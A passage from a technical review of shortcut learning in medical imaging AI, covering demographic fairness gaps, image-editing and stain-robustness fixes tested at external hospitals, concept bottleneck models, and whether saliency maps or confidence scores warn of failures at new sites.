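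The equation shows which group lost more, but not why. Women's images might differ more between the two hospitals, or the mix of diseases might. Part of the rise in errors may also come from the decision threshold, the score above which the model gives a positive answer. For each collection, the team chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which balances missed positives against false ones. Images with no finding are about four times as common in MIMIC as in CheXpert. When the target label is more common, the threshold that maximizes F1 is usually lower, and a lower threshold labels more ill patients as healthy in both groups.

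### What fairness gaps leave out

A shared threshold can create a fairness gap even if the model ranks patients equally well within each group. If older patients generally receive higher scores for an enlarged heart, the model will detect a larger share of the cases among them but also raise more false alarms. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models at the two hospitals that recorded race. None of the models had a statistically significant race difference in AUROC within either hospital. The researchers suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model to remove a difference.

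In Yang's study, choosing a threshold for an outside collection required correct diagnoses from that collection. A hospital without its own labelled images would have to keep the developer's threshold, and the gaps there could be larger or smaller than the published ones. When the team balanced the test data so that disease was equally common across age and race groups, some gaps shrank but significant ones remained, so differences in disease rates do not fully explain the gaps.

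A model can also have a small gap because it performs equally badly for every group. *FairLLaVA* (2026) reports that several general-purpose and medical AI models tested on MIMIC had small gaps but much lower overall performance than the best models. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by setting a minimum AUROC.

Their measurements do not show whether the models began making errors because of another shortcut. Suppose removing age information made a pneumothorax detector rely more on the chest drains used to treat it. If drains were equally common among young and old patients, the age gap could shrink while the model missed more untreated patients of every age. To check for this, the team would have had to compare the repaired and unrepaired models on patients without drains.

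### When age or sex is medically relevant

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, question whether developers should try to remove demographic information at all. Their simplest example is breast cancer, which is far more common in women than in men, so a model can't predict it accurately from features that contain no information about sex.

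Removing demographic information from a model's features sets a minimum on its errors when disease rates differ between groups. If the features have the same distribution in two groups, the model must flag the same share of patients in each, and the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their disease rates. For example, if 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have a disease, a perfect model would flag exactly those shares. A model that flags 20% of each group will miss at least a third of the ill older patients and falsely flag at least one in nine healthy younger patients.

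Removing the information only among patients with the same diagnosis, as CDANN does, avoids this conflict. But illness may also be more severe, or look different, in one group. The features can then match across groups only if the model treats patients with different degrees of illness as alike. Petersen and colleagues add that invariance is a property of a model on a particular dataset, so a model that is invariant at one hospital may not be at another.

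In the follow-up paper *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) prove that a change in disease rates affects the two kinds of removal differently. Features that matched across two whole groups may no longer match, because the mix of ill and healthy patients has changed. Features that matched within each diagnosis still match, provided the disease looks the same as before in each group.

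They also tested both kinds of model on CheXpert, after removing half of the ill women to make disease rarer among women. The results below are for edema (fluid in the lungs). The error-rate gap covers both missed cases and false alarms, and the last column shows how much women and men differed in how often a positive prediction was correct.

| Features match between the sexes | AUROC for edema | Best probe for sex | Error-rate gap | Gap in correct positives |
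|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not required | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Across all patients | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Within each diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Both kinds of removal narrowed the error-rate gap while reducing AUROC only slightly, and the results for an enlarged heart were similar. However, the reliability of positive predictions came to differ more between women and men. Probes could also still predict sex better than chance, so the removal was incomplete. On Dutch census data, where the same technique hid the group almost completely, matching across everyone raised the error-rate gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because the methods in those studies only partly removed the demographic information. They still see a case for reducing this information where a model holds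 more than it needs.

DANN's partial removal of demographic information could help explain why it did well in Yang's tests. In theory, CDANN would have been the better choice if only disease rates had differed between hospitals, but the images differed too. None of these experiments shows whether DANN's advantage came from the information it removed or the information it left in.

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* proves that removing demographic information can help performance only if the link between group and label changes between the training and test data. If both follow the same distribution, removing information that an ordinary model would use also removes useful evidence.

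In the same paper, the researchers tested this with 660 training runs on X-ray, skin and eye images. They created a bias against one group in the training data by dropping cases, altering images or changing labels, and then tested the models on unaltered data from the same collections. Adversarial removal helped the disadvantaged group when the images had been altered and the groups were easy to tell apart. It helped little against the other two biases, and when the groups were hard to tell apart, it substantially lowered accuracy for both groups. A hospital's data may contain all three biases at once, and developers rarely know which are present.

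### Testing whether the information causes the gap

Some use of age may be justified, so developers need a way to tell when a model's use of it is harmful. Sharma's matched test checks whether erasing age also removes evidence of disease. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) instead test whether unfairness changes with the amount of age information in the model. They call the effect of an attribute such as age a shortcut if it alters fairness without considerably improving performance.

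Their method attaches an age predictor to the disease model and varies the strength and sign of its training signal. A positive signal makes the network store more information about age, and a negative one, applied through gradient reversal as in DANN, makes it store less. For the chest X-ray tests, the team trained 125 models across 25 strengths. They measured how well a new predictor could predict age from each model's features and how much the model's error rates varied with age. If models with more age information are consistently less fair, the test indicates a shortcut.

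| Task and training data | Age difference, patients with and without the condition | Correlation of age information with unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Effusion, stronger link to age | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Effusion, balanced by age | About 0 | −0.12 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | 0.18 |

Brown and colleagues found a shortcut in the first two cases but not in the others. The acne model stored a lot of age information and was markedly less likely to recognise acne in older patients, but changing how much it stored had no consistent effect on this gap. Brown and colleagues suggest that acne may look different in older people or be labelled less accurately. However, the findings on acne and on the original effusion data are based on similar correlations that fell on either side of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.075 and p = 0.016), so the contrast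 between them is weak.

When the team compared models trained on different datasets, the amount of demographic information a model stored was a poor guide to its fairness. Among effusion models with similar amounts of age information, error rates changed by about 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and 47% after training on data with the stronger link. Yang and colleagues found that models with more demographic information had larger fairness gaps, but they compared models trained for the same task on the same data. A probe result may therefore help a developer choose between versions of one model.

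The test also produces candidate repairs. With the stronger link, gradient reversal roughly halved the unfairness but slightly lowered AUROC, whereas balancing the original data by age made the models fairer without lowering it. For race and an enlarged heart on CheXpert, the test detected a shortcut (a correlation of 0.47), and some of the fairer models performed as well as the original. These results are all internal, so they don't show whether the repaired models would stay fairer at another hospital.

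### More recent tests

Several newer studies also test within one collection. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from the features of pretrained models. This reduced the gaps between age groups in how often ill CheXpert patients were called healthy. They fitted the eraser on all patients, including those in the test set, because they wanted to study its effects rather than propose a usable fix. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares a new removal method with DANN and GroupDRO on the same four tasks as Yang's study, using 34,809 test images from CheXpert.

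*FAST-CAD* (2025) reports an external test in another field, non-contact stroke diagnosis. Its model combines adversarial removal of demographic information with GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the worst-served group. The researchers tested it on 860 people from a more rural population, recorded at home with consumer cameras. AUROC fell by 7.4%, the smallest drop among the methods compared, and was 81.9% in the worst group. Because the model uses both methods, this result can't show how much each contributed to its robustness.

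## External tests of fixes for findings, devices and scanner differences

Cues other than age, sex and race can also change between hospitals. Radiographs show other diseases, medical devices, the direction of the X-ray beam and the contrast settings of the machine. Tissue slides show how a laboratory stained and scanned them. Researchers have proposed many fixes for such cues but have tested few at hospitals not involved in development.

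### Adding one finding at a time

A chest X-ray model usually predicts many findings at once, and very ill patients tend to have several. The model may therefore raise its pneumonia score because it detects fluid around the lungs, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an image editor to measure this effect. Given a radiograph and a short description of a finding, the editor adds the finding and leaves most of the anatomy unchanged. It combines RoentGen, an existing generator of synthetic radiographs, with a standard image-editing method, and neither needed further training.

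A radiologist and a radiology resident reviewed 800 edited images and judged 93% of them realistic. In a 2025 preprint, the team acknowledged that the readers had seen no real images for comparison. For the published version, they ran a second review that mixed real and edited images, and 97% of the edited ones passed. The editor reliably added six of the eight findings tested, and the team dropped the other two. However, an unintended enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of the images meant to show edema and in 35% to 50% of those meant to show other findings.

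The researchers then took radiographs with no recorded disease, added one finding to each, and measured how the scores for all the other findings changed. They expressed each score as a percentile of the model's usual scores to compare models with different scales. In all four public models they tested, adding a finding changed the scores for unrelated findings. Adding a lung mass raised every other score from Ark+, a large model trained on many collections, by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some score changes are reasonable, since edema often comes with an enlarged heart, but adding edema should not raise the score for a hernia.

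For the fix, Cooke and colleagues used the same editor to create 136,000 synthetic radiographs, then trained a new network on these and 65,315 real NIH radiographs. Each edit was meant to add a single finding but sometimes introduced a second, so they set the training target for each unrequested finding to the rate at which the readers had seen it. Each cell of the table gives the AUROC of a public model trained only on real NIH images, followed by that of the new network.

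| Finding | NIH (internal) | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 → 0.950 | 0.756 → 0.809 | 0.734 → 0.798 | 0.890 → 0.907 |
| Edema | 0.766 → 0.901 | 0.682 → 0.760 | 0.702 → 0.762 | 0.762 → 0.796 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.862 → 0.909 | 0.813 → 0.881 | 0.822 → 0.851 | 0.832 → 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 → 0.746 | 0.521 → 0.541 | 0.525 → 0.549 | 0.664 → 0.675 |
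| Hernia | 0.820 → 0.922 | 0.660 → 0.881 | – | 0.784 → 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 → 0.854 | 0.617 → 0.606 | 0.565 → 0.578 | 0.841 → 0.833 |

CheXpert and PadChest are the external tests. The new network scored higher in 10 of the 11 comparisons on these two datasets, but most of the gains were smaller than on NIH images, and pneumonia detection on CheXpert remained close to chance. MIMIC-CXR is only partly external because, although the network was not trained on real MIMIC-CXR images, RoentGen was trained on that collection to generate radiographs.

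This is good evidence that the new network works better at unseen hospitals, but weaker evidence that it does so because it relies less on other findings. The public model came from another group, which used its own training recipe and split of the NIH data. The synthetic images also tripled the size of the training set, added many examples of rare findings such as hernia, and introduced the image style of a second hospital. Any of these differences could raise AUROC. The public NIH model had also reacted less to unrelated findings than its counterpart trained on several collections, so there was less reliance on them to remove. A fairer comparison would be with a network trained on the same number of synthetic images, in which findings occur together as often as they do in real patients.

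### A shortcut in reverse

When Cooke and colleagues repeated the editing test on the new network, most of the unwanted reactions were gone. The network still gave high pneumonia scores to images with an added lung mass, and high enlarged-heart scores to images with added edema. It also tended to underpredict a finding when another was present, which the team calls negative shortcut learning. This happened because each edit in the synthetic images added only one finding, so the network learned that one finding makes the others less likely.

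Erasing chest drains with LEACE had a similar effect, turning a cue for disease into a cue against it. Patients with heart failure often have an enlarged heart, edema and effusion together, and a network with a negative shortcut could underrate all three. The problem would matter most at a hospital with many such patients. The published AUROCs pool all patients, so they don't measure how much accuracy the network loses on patients with several findings.

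Cooke and colleagues describe the effect as slight and suggest training on images with several added findings, or recalibrating the scores. They found it because they tested the repaired network with the same edits that had exposed the original problem. Those edits cover six findings and would not reveal a growing dependence on drains, position markers or the hospital.

### Flipping the view and removing devices

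When staff take a chest radiograph, the beam usually passes from back to front through patients who can stand and from front to back through those who must lie down, so the view can indicate how ill a patient is. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) presents RadCF, a generator that redraws a radiograph as if the beam had passed in the opposite direction.

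They selected training sets of NIH images in which view and pleural effusion were correlated to different degrees. In the most extreme set, 81% of back-to-front images showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of front-to-back images. They trained networks to detect effusion and counted how often flipping the view changed the diagnosis. They then tried three fixes, each of which doubled the training set. The table gives average results for the most extreme set.

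| Training | AUROC, real images | AUROC, flipped images | Diagnoses changed by flipping | AUROC gap between views, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.703 | 0.531 | 59% | 0.084 |
| Repeating rare combinations | 0.734 | 0.581 | 47% | 0.030 |
| Cropping, rotating and recolouring | 0.714 | 0.528 | 66% | 0.036 |
| Adding view-flipped copies | 0.712 | 0.683 | 12% | 0.071 |

Training on flipped copies made the network far less sensitive to flipping. Repeating the rare combinations helped much less, probably because there were so few of them. Only 31 of the 5,904 training images were front-to-back views showing an effusion. But on real images, the flipped copies barely changed AUROC, and the gap between the two views stayed almost as large. Repeating the rare combinations did slightly better on both measures, although the differences are within the variation between runs.

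The case for the fix therefore rests mainly on synthetic test images. Xing and colleagues used one version of their generator for training and another for testing, so that the network could not pass merely by learning the first version's artifacts. This was sensible, but the two versions share a design and may share some flaws. Flipping the view may also change the disease shown in the image. In tests of the generator, a separate classifier's output matched the original effusion label on 73% of view-flipped images, compared with 81% to 83% after edits to sex or age. In Alavi's theory, edits that change the disease but keep the label are "bad edits", which train a model to rely less on the core feature.

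Xing and colleagues named the X-ray view as the shortcut and tested whether the repaired network still responded to it. They did not test whether the network had come to rely on another cue, and they trained and tested it only on NIH images. They initialized the generator from a model pretrained on CheXpert, but did not test any effusion detector on patients from a new hospital.

The team also adapted RadCF to remove medical devices from images in BRAX, another chest X-ray collection with different equipment and patients. A classifier detected the intended change in 73% of cases. They did not use these edits to repair a diagnostic model, so the closest external evidence on devices is still Zhao and colleagues' test of a retrained pneumothorax detector on patients without drains.

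### Contrast and sharpness

A drain occupies one part of an image, so developers can mask it or paint it out. Contrast and sharpness affect every pixel, including those that show the disease. Both depend on the X-ray machine, its settings and the manufacturer's processing software. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to check a dataset for such cues before training a diagnostic model on it.

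The team took 46,894 normal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, split them at random and changed the contrast of one half. Because none of the radiographs showed disease, a network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only contrast. The team trained a second detector for sharpness in the same way. They accepted a detector only if it did no better than chance at separating COVID-19 patients from others in a dataset believed to be free of the shortcut, and separated them perfectly after the team added the shortcut.

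The dataset for this check came from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where patients with and without COVID-19 had attended the same hospitals during the same months, so equipment was unlikely to differ between the two groups. The team then ran the detectors on other collections. In COVIDx, a popular public dataset, sharpness alone separated COVID-19 images from the rest with an AUROC of 0.84, and contrast alone with 0.81. In three other collections, the detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.56.

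Zhang and colleagues next trained one diagnostic model on COVIDx and one on the Henry Ford data, and tested both on these three collections.

| Training data | Internal test | Wisconsin | Spain (11 hospitals) | MIDRC (several institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The model with a perfect internal score was nearly useless at other sites, while the model with a mediocre internal score kept its performance at every site. A developer who compared only internal scores would have chosen the wrong model, as with Zech's balanced cohorts.

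Nobody repaired a model in this study. The Henry Ford result shows what careful data collection can achieve when ill and healthy patients come from the same place and period. It does not show that contrast and sharpness caused the whole failure of the COVIDx model, because the detectors cover only those two cues and the datasets may differ in many others. Zhang and colleagues suggest standardising contrast and sharpness across images but leave this to future work. They warn that it will be difficult because models also need contrast and fine detail to recognise disease.

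Their contrast detector also separated RoentGen's synthetic images from real MIMIC-CXR radiographs almost perfectly. About two thirds of Cooke and colleagues' training images were synthetic, and hernias were far more common among these than among real radiographs, so the synthetic look could have become a cue for hernia. Cooke and colleagues saw no major change in pixel brightness after editing, which is somewhat reassuring, but their synthetic training images all began as RoentGen images, not real ones.

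### Hospital signatures on tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin slices of tissue, stained with the dyes hematoxylin and eosin, under a microscope. Dye strength, preservation methods and the scanners that digitise the slides all vary between hospitals. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied slides from more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection with contributions from many hospitals.

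A network could tell which hospital had submitted a slide, with an average AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998 depending on the type of cancer. Zech and colleagues had found something similar for radiographs. Differences between the patients explain little of the network's performance, since a model given only clinical characteristics such as age and tumour stage averaged 0.623.

Stain normalization, the usual remedy, adjusts the colours of every slide towards a common standard. Howard and colleagues tried several versions, and the average AUROC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.85 with each one. Normalization made some colour measurements more similar across hospitals but had little effect on measurements of texture.

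They also ran a simulation with slides from a single hospital, to limit other differences. When they gave a group of slides an artificial stain defect, a network identified the group perfectly. After normalization, it still identified the group with an AUROC of at least 0.934. Normalization addresses colour, the difference people notice first, but a network can still use the differences that remain.

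Howard and colleagues tested how much this matters for diagnosis by keeping each hospital's slides together, so that every test slide came from a hospital absent from training. They used an optimisation method to keep the outcomes balanced. Compared with the more common random split, which puts slides from the same hospital in both the training and the test data, AUROC fell by 0.069 on average and by as much as 0.291 across 58 characteristics, such as genetic mutations and tumour stage. Of the 56 characteristics that networks had seemed able to predict, 20 were no longer detectable. Separating hospitals does not fix the model, but it prevents reliance on the hospital signature from raising the test score.

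### Do pathology foundation models still encode the hospital?

Many pathology systems now start from a foundation model, which turns small patches of a slide into features. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) examined ten of these models and found that all of them strongly encoded which hospital a slide came from. The features predicted the hospital more accurately than they predicted the type of tissue or cancer. When classifiers built on the features mistook one cancer for another, it was often because the image resembled images of the wrong cancer from the same hospital.

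Kömen and colleagues followed this with PathoROB, a public benchmark covering 34 hospitals. Its main measure, the robustness index, looks at the images whose features lie closest to those of each test image:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS).

SO counts neighbours with the same diagnosis or tissue type from another hospital, and OS counts neighbours with a different one from the same hospital. A score of 1 means that all the counted neighbours match in biology, and a score below 0.5 means that most match only in hospital. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on PathoROB. Stain normalization combined with a statistical correction of the features did not eliminate the loss of performance between hospitals. Some models seem consistently more robust than others. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation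 Models* (2026) applies a different measure to 20 models and finds similar rankings on three benchmarks.

In 2026, two groups tried to repair the foundation models themselves. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten models and raised the average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. Their clearest example is Phikon-v2, tested on lymph node slides from five Dutch hospitals that had supplied no data for the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model's features fell into clusters that partly matched the hospitals but were unrelated to whether the tissue contained cancer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the clusters scored 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for cancer. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.01 for hospital and 0.67 for cancer.

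This is some of the strongest evidence that a fix can carry over to new hospitals. Average performance on three sets of other tasks also improved, including predicting gene activity from tissue. But the result varied between models. The older Phikon model's index on the Dutch slides rose from 0.011 to only 0.244, so its features still mainly reflected the hospital.

Filiot and colleagues did not publish their training method, as the second group points out in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). That group's own method, SPECTRA, is public. It uses a set of tissue samples that one institution prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven scanners. For each batch, the method does the following:

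1. It picks two combinations of stain and scanner, and 900 locations in the tissue.
2. The model turns each location into features under both combinations.
3. Training pulls together the two versions of each location and pushes different locations apart.

All the candidates for a match share one stain and one scanner, so the model has to use the tissue rather than the scanner to pick the right candidate.

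SPECTRA raised the robustness index of all seven models tested, from between 0.47 and 0.86 to between 0.84 and 0.91. With stains and scanners left out of training, the fine-tuned models picked out the matching location from 256 candidates more than 99% of the time when only the scanner differed, and 88% to 93% of the time when only the stain differed. But the researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so its hospitals influenced the choice of models and don't count as an external test. In a more independent test, on 38 classification tasks from another cancer collection, every model's AUROC rose, by 0.009 to 0.038.

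Unlike tests that look for a single cue, the robustness index can detect when a model switches from one hospital cue to another. If a model stopped using stain colour but started using the texture left by a scanner, images from the same hospital would still lie close together and the index would stay low. The index cannot detect a shortcut that works the same way in every hospital, as drains often do. The fix is also incomplete, since at an index of 0.9, one in ten of the neighbours counted still comes from the same hospital and the wrong class.

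In SPECTRA, accuracy on a classification task built from TCGA slides fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points. In TCGA, each code for a slide's source belongs to one hospital and one type of cancer, so recognising the source can reveal the answer. Accuracy should therefore fall if a model stops using the hospital, but also if it loses useful information about the tissue. The researchers say their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

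Training the model to treat differently stained samples as identical could teach it to ignore real biological differences, because the samples come from neighbouring slices of tissue, which do not contain exactly the same cells. Howard's method offers a partial check. If the original model loses its advantage when training and test slides come from different hospitals, the hospital signature probably explained that advantage.

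### Restricting a model to medical concepts

All of these fixes depend on someone listing what a model should ignore. A concept bottleneck model instead depends on a list of what it should use. It scores an image on a set of concepts that people can understand, such as whether part of the lung looks hazy, and then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind the fairness tests, built such a model, KnoBo, for radiographs and skin images.

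The method does not require anyone to name a shortcut. A language model uses medical literature to generate 150 concepts, phrased as questions. For each question, a simple classifier learns to predict the answer from image features, with the correct answers taken from written reports. The final step takes a weighted sum of the concept scores and penalizes any weight whose sign is the opposite of the one a language model predicts.

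The researchers tested KnoBo on ten datasets in which a cue such as sex or hospital matched the diagnosis in training and pointed to the opposite diagnosis in the test. The table gives accuracy on some of these reversed tests, where guessing would score 50%. The linear classifier uses the same kind of image features as KnoBo but no concepts.

| Shortcut | Fine-tuned network | Linear classifier | KnoBo |
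|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (X-ray) | 30.9% | 46.7% | 78.6% |
| Age (X-ray) | 3.2% | 11.4% | 38.8% |
| Patient position (X-ray) | 2.7% | 17.0% | 45.3% |
| NIH or CheXpert (X-ray) | 0.1% | 6.8% | 52.3% |
| Hospital (skin) | 10.0% | 27.1% | 77.5% |

These are large improvements. The team selected each model on validation data in which the shortcut still worked, as a developer with no access to a new hospital would have to do. Some of the earlier fixes benefited from not having this restriction. The loss of accuracy on other data was moderate. Across the five X-ray datasets, KnoBo scored 89.7% on data with the original link, compared with 96.7% for the fine-tuned network. On ordinary X-ray datasets without a planted link, KnoBo scored 73.1% and the linear classifier 73.8%. On ordinary skin datasets the loss was larger, from 84.3% for the fine-tuned network to 78.1% for KnoBo.

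But several of KnoBo's scores are no better than guessing. On the reversed age and position tests, its scores are below 50%, which suggests that the model was still using the shortcut. On the two X-ray collections, it avoided the near-total failure of the other models but was still not a useful diagnostic tool.

Letting a model use other image features alongside the same concepts removed almost all of KnoBo's gain, so restricting the model to the concepts matters. However, a network trained on the same concept labels without a bottleneck averaged 55.1% on the reversed X-ray tests, close to KnoBo's 58.8%. Much of the improvement on radiographs may therefore come from training on the concept labels rather than from the bottleneck. The bottleneck made more difference when the shortcut was the hospital, raising accuracy on the skin images from 27.9% to 77.5%.

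None of these tests used an unseen hospital, because both sources in each hospital experiment also supplied training images. The tests measure what happens when a known link reverses. That reversal is harsher than most real changes of site, but the tests are easier in other respects because the equipment is familiar.

The concept scores can also depend on a shortcut. Two medical students rated a sample of the X-ray concepts at an average of 3.70 out of 4 for relevance to diagnosis, but only 2.77 for how well someone could verify them in an image. A classifier trained to detect a concept that is hard to see may learn whatever accompanies it in the reports. If a concept classifier for pneumothorax learned to detect drains, the drain would still influence the diagnosis, but the model's explanation would show only a medically sensible concept with a high score.

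## Whether explanations reveal a failed fix at a new hospital

A hospital that starts using a repaired model has images and predictions from the first day, but confirmed diagnoses accumulate slowly. Its staff therefore need a warning of failure that requires few or no confirmed diagnoses. Attribution maps could provide one, because a map that highlights the corner of a radiograph suggests that something is wrong. Most studies of such warnings examined models that had not been repaired, but a repaired model can fail in the same ways.

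### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so a detector could tell them apart by any difference between the sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such detectors to see what they had learned in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). One dataset combined 408 COVID-19 radiographs from publications and websites with 112,120 negative radiographs from the NIH. In the other, both kinds came from the same region of Spain, although the negative images came from a single hospital and a different period.

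Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish data. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the first dataset. Simpler networks had the same problem. The loss persisted when Spanish images were counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling probably doesn't explain it.

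The team then used attribution maps to look for the cause. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted left-right markers, arrows or the edges of the image. The researchers also trained generators to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. The generators changed the brightness of the lungs, as real disease would, but also the markers and image edges.

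Finally, the team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches had as large an effect.

The external test, which needed labels, had already shown that the models failed, and the explanations helped to show why. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that an external test can miss shortcuts. Patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets, and the models used this difference. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam in images from the other dataset. Like the drains that Zech and colleagues warn about, such cues can inflate a model's score at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of COVID-19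 account for only a minority of their models' performance.

### Does a plausible map mean a correct prediction?

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether saliency maps can warn staff about individual errors. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH images, then tested both on 21,834 other NIH radiographs, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each combination of a radiograph and a possible finding counted as one decision, for a total of 303,768 decisions per model. When a model called a finding present, it was wrong 47% to 66% of the time, depending on the model and site.

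The researchers measured how plausible a map was by its anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = share of the attribution inside the chest / share of the image that the chest occupies.

Enrichment is the chest's share of the attribution divided by its share of the image, because hospitals frame radiographs differently. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the attribution, enrichment is 1.6. A map that spreads attribution evenly scores 1.

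Three hypotheses were specified in advance. The first was that maps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital. The second was that maps for false alarms would be less concentrated than maps for correct flags. The third was that adding enrichment to the model's confidence would improve error detection outside the NIH.

The maps changed between hospitals. The convolutional network's maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, while the transformer's became more concentrated in some cases and less in others. Staff may therefore be able to use a shift in the maps to detect that the images are different, but not to judge whether the predictions are worse.

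The table covers the other two hypotheses. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. "Margin" is the distance between the model's score and its decision threshold. "Combined confidence" also depends on whether the prediction changes when the image is mirrored.

| Model and test site | Margin | Enrichment | Combined confidence | Combined confidence and enrichment |
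|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Adding enrichment to a detector calibrated at the NIH never helped noticeably, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 at any site. In Hanoi, it made the convolutional network's detector worse. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector had learned to treat concentrated maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were less often wrong than others with similar confidence.

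Much of this reversal probably came from which findings the model flagged at each site and how often it was wrong about each. Enrichment within single findings was close to chance at both sites. The NIH labels are also noisier, so some apparent false alarms there may have been real disease.

Chapagai and colleagues then refitted the detector with local labels. This still didn't help it identify false alarms, but it did help with missed findings, raising the score by up to 0.052. A hospital would need labelled cases for that gain, and the researchers think it would do better to use them for adjusting thresholds and confidence scores.

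The way the maps are built partly explains the result. In the convolutional network, summing the full map over all positions gives

Σ M = N(z − b),

where N is the number of positions, z is the model's score for the finding and b is a constant. The map therefore spreads the evidence behind the score across the image and provides no independent check on it. A confident false alarm needs strong evidence from somewhere, and in these images that was usually the chest. Enrichment would also be a poor test for reliance on drains, because much of a drain lies inside the chest. The study used only this one summary of each map and did not test how radiologists would use the maps themselves.

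### Confidence as a warning

Confidence was a modest predictor of which flags were wrong, but a more dependable one than enrichment. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

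Confidence scores can still mislead staff who take them literally. Zhang, Lam and colleagues trained two networks on CheXpert and tested them on MIMIC (*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, 2026). They adjusted the networks' confidence with temperature scaling, which divides each raw score by a constant chosen using the original hospital's data. Each constant was below 1, so this pushed probabilities towards 0 or 1.

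On MIMIC, temperature scaling increased the average confidence of wrong predictions for both networks and both diseases tested. For one network's predictions of pleural effusion, it rose from 0.72 to 0.76. Temperature scaling doesn't change which predictions for a disease are most confident, so staff could still review the least confident ones first. But they could not assume that nine in ten predictions made with 90% confidence are correct.

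### When the threshold fails

Chapagai and colleagues also found a failure that removing a shortcut would not obviously repair. They chose each decision threshold on NIH images. At Stanford, the convolutional network's sensitivity for edema (the share of cases it detected) fell from 0.424 to 0.008, or one case in 121, although its AUROC for edema was still above 0.82. Its sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 0.409 to 0.136. The transformer detected no edema cases, although its AUROC was 0.76.

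These results are compatible because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. If every score falls by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but few ill patients reach the old threshold. Lowering the threshold would recover many of the missed cases without retraining. Stopping the model from relying on drains or markers might not correct such a shift, and a fix that changes the model's scores may itself require a new threshold.

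Staff at a hospital where edema is common could notice a failure this severe without checking any diagnoses, because the model would flag so few patients. The published counts imply that the convolutional network flagged edema in at most seven of the 720 Stanford radiographs, although 121 showed it. But the number of flags can also fall because fewer patients are ill, and it can stay steady even if the model starts flagging different patients. The study did not test flag counts as a warning system.

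### What probes found in MedCLIP

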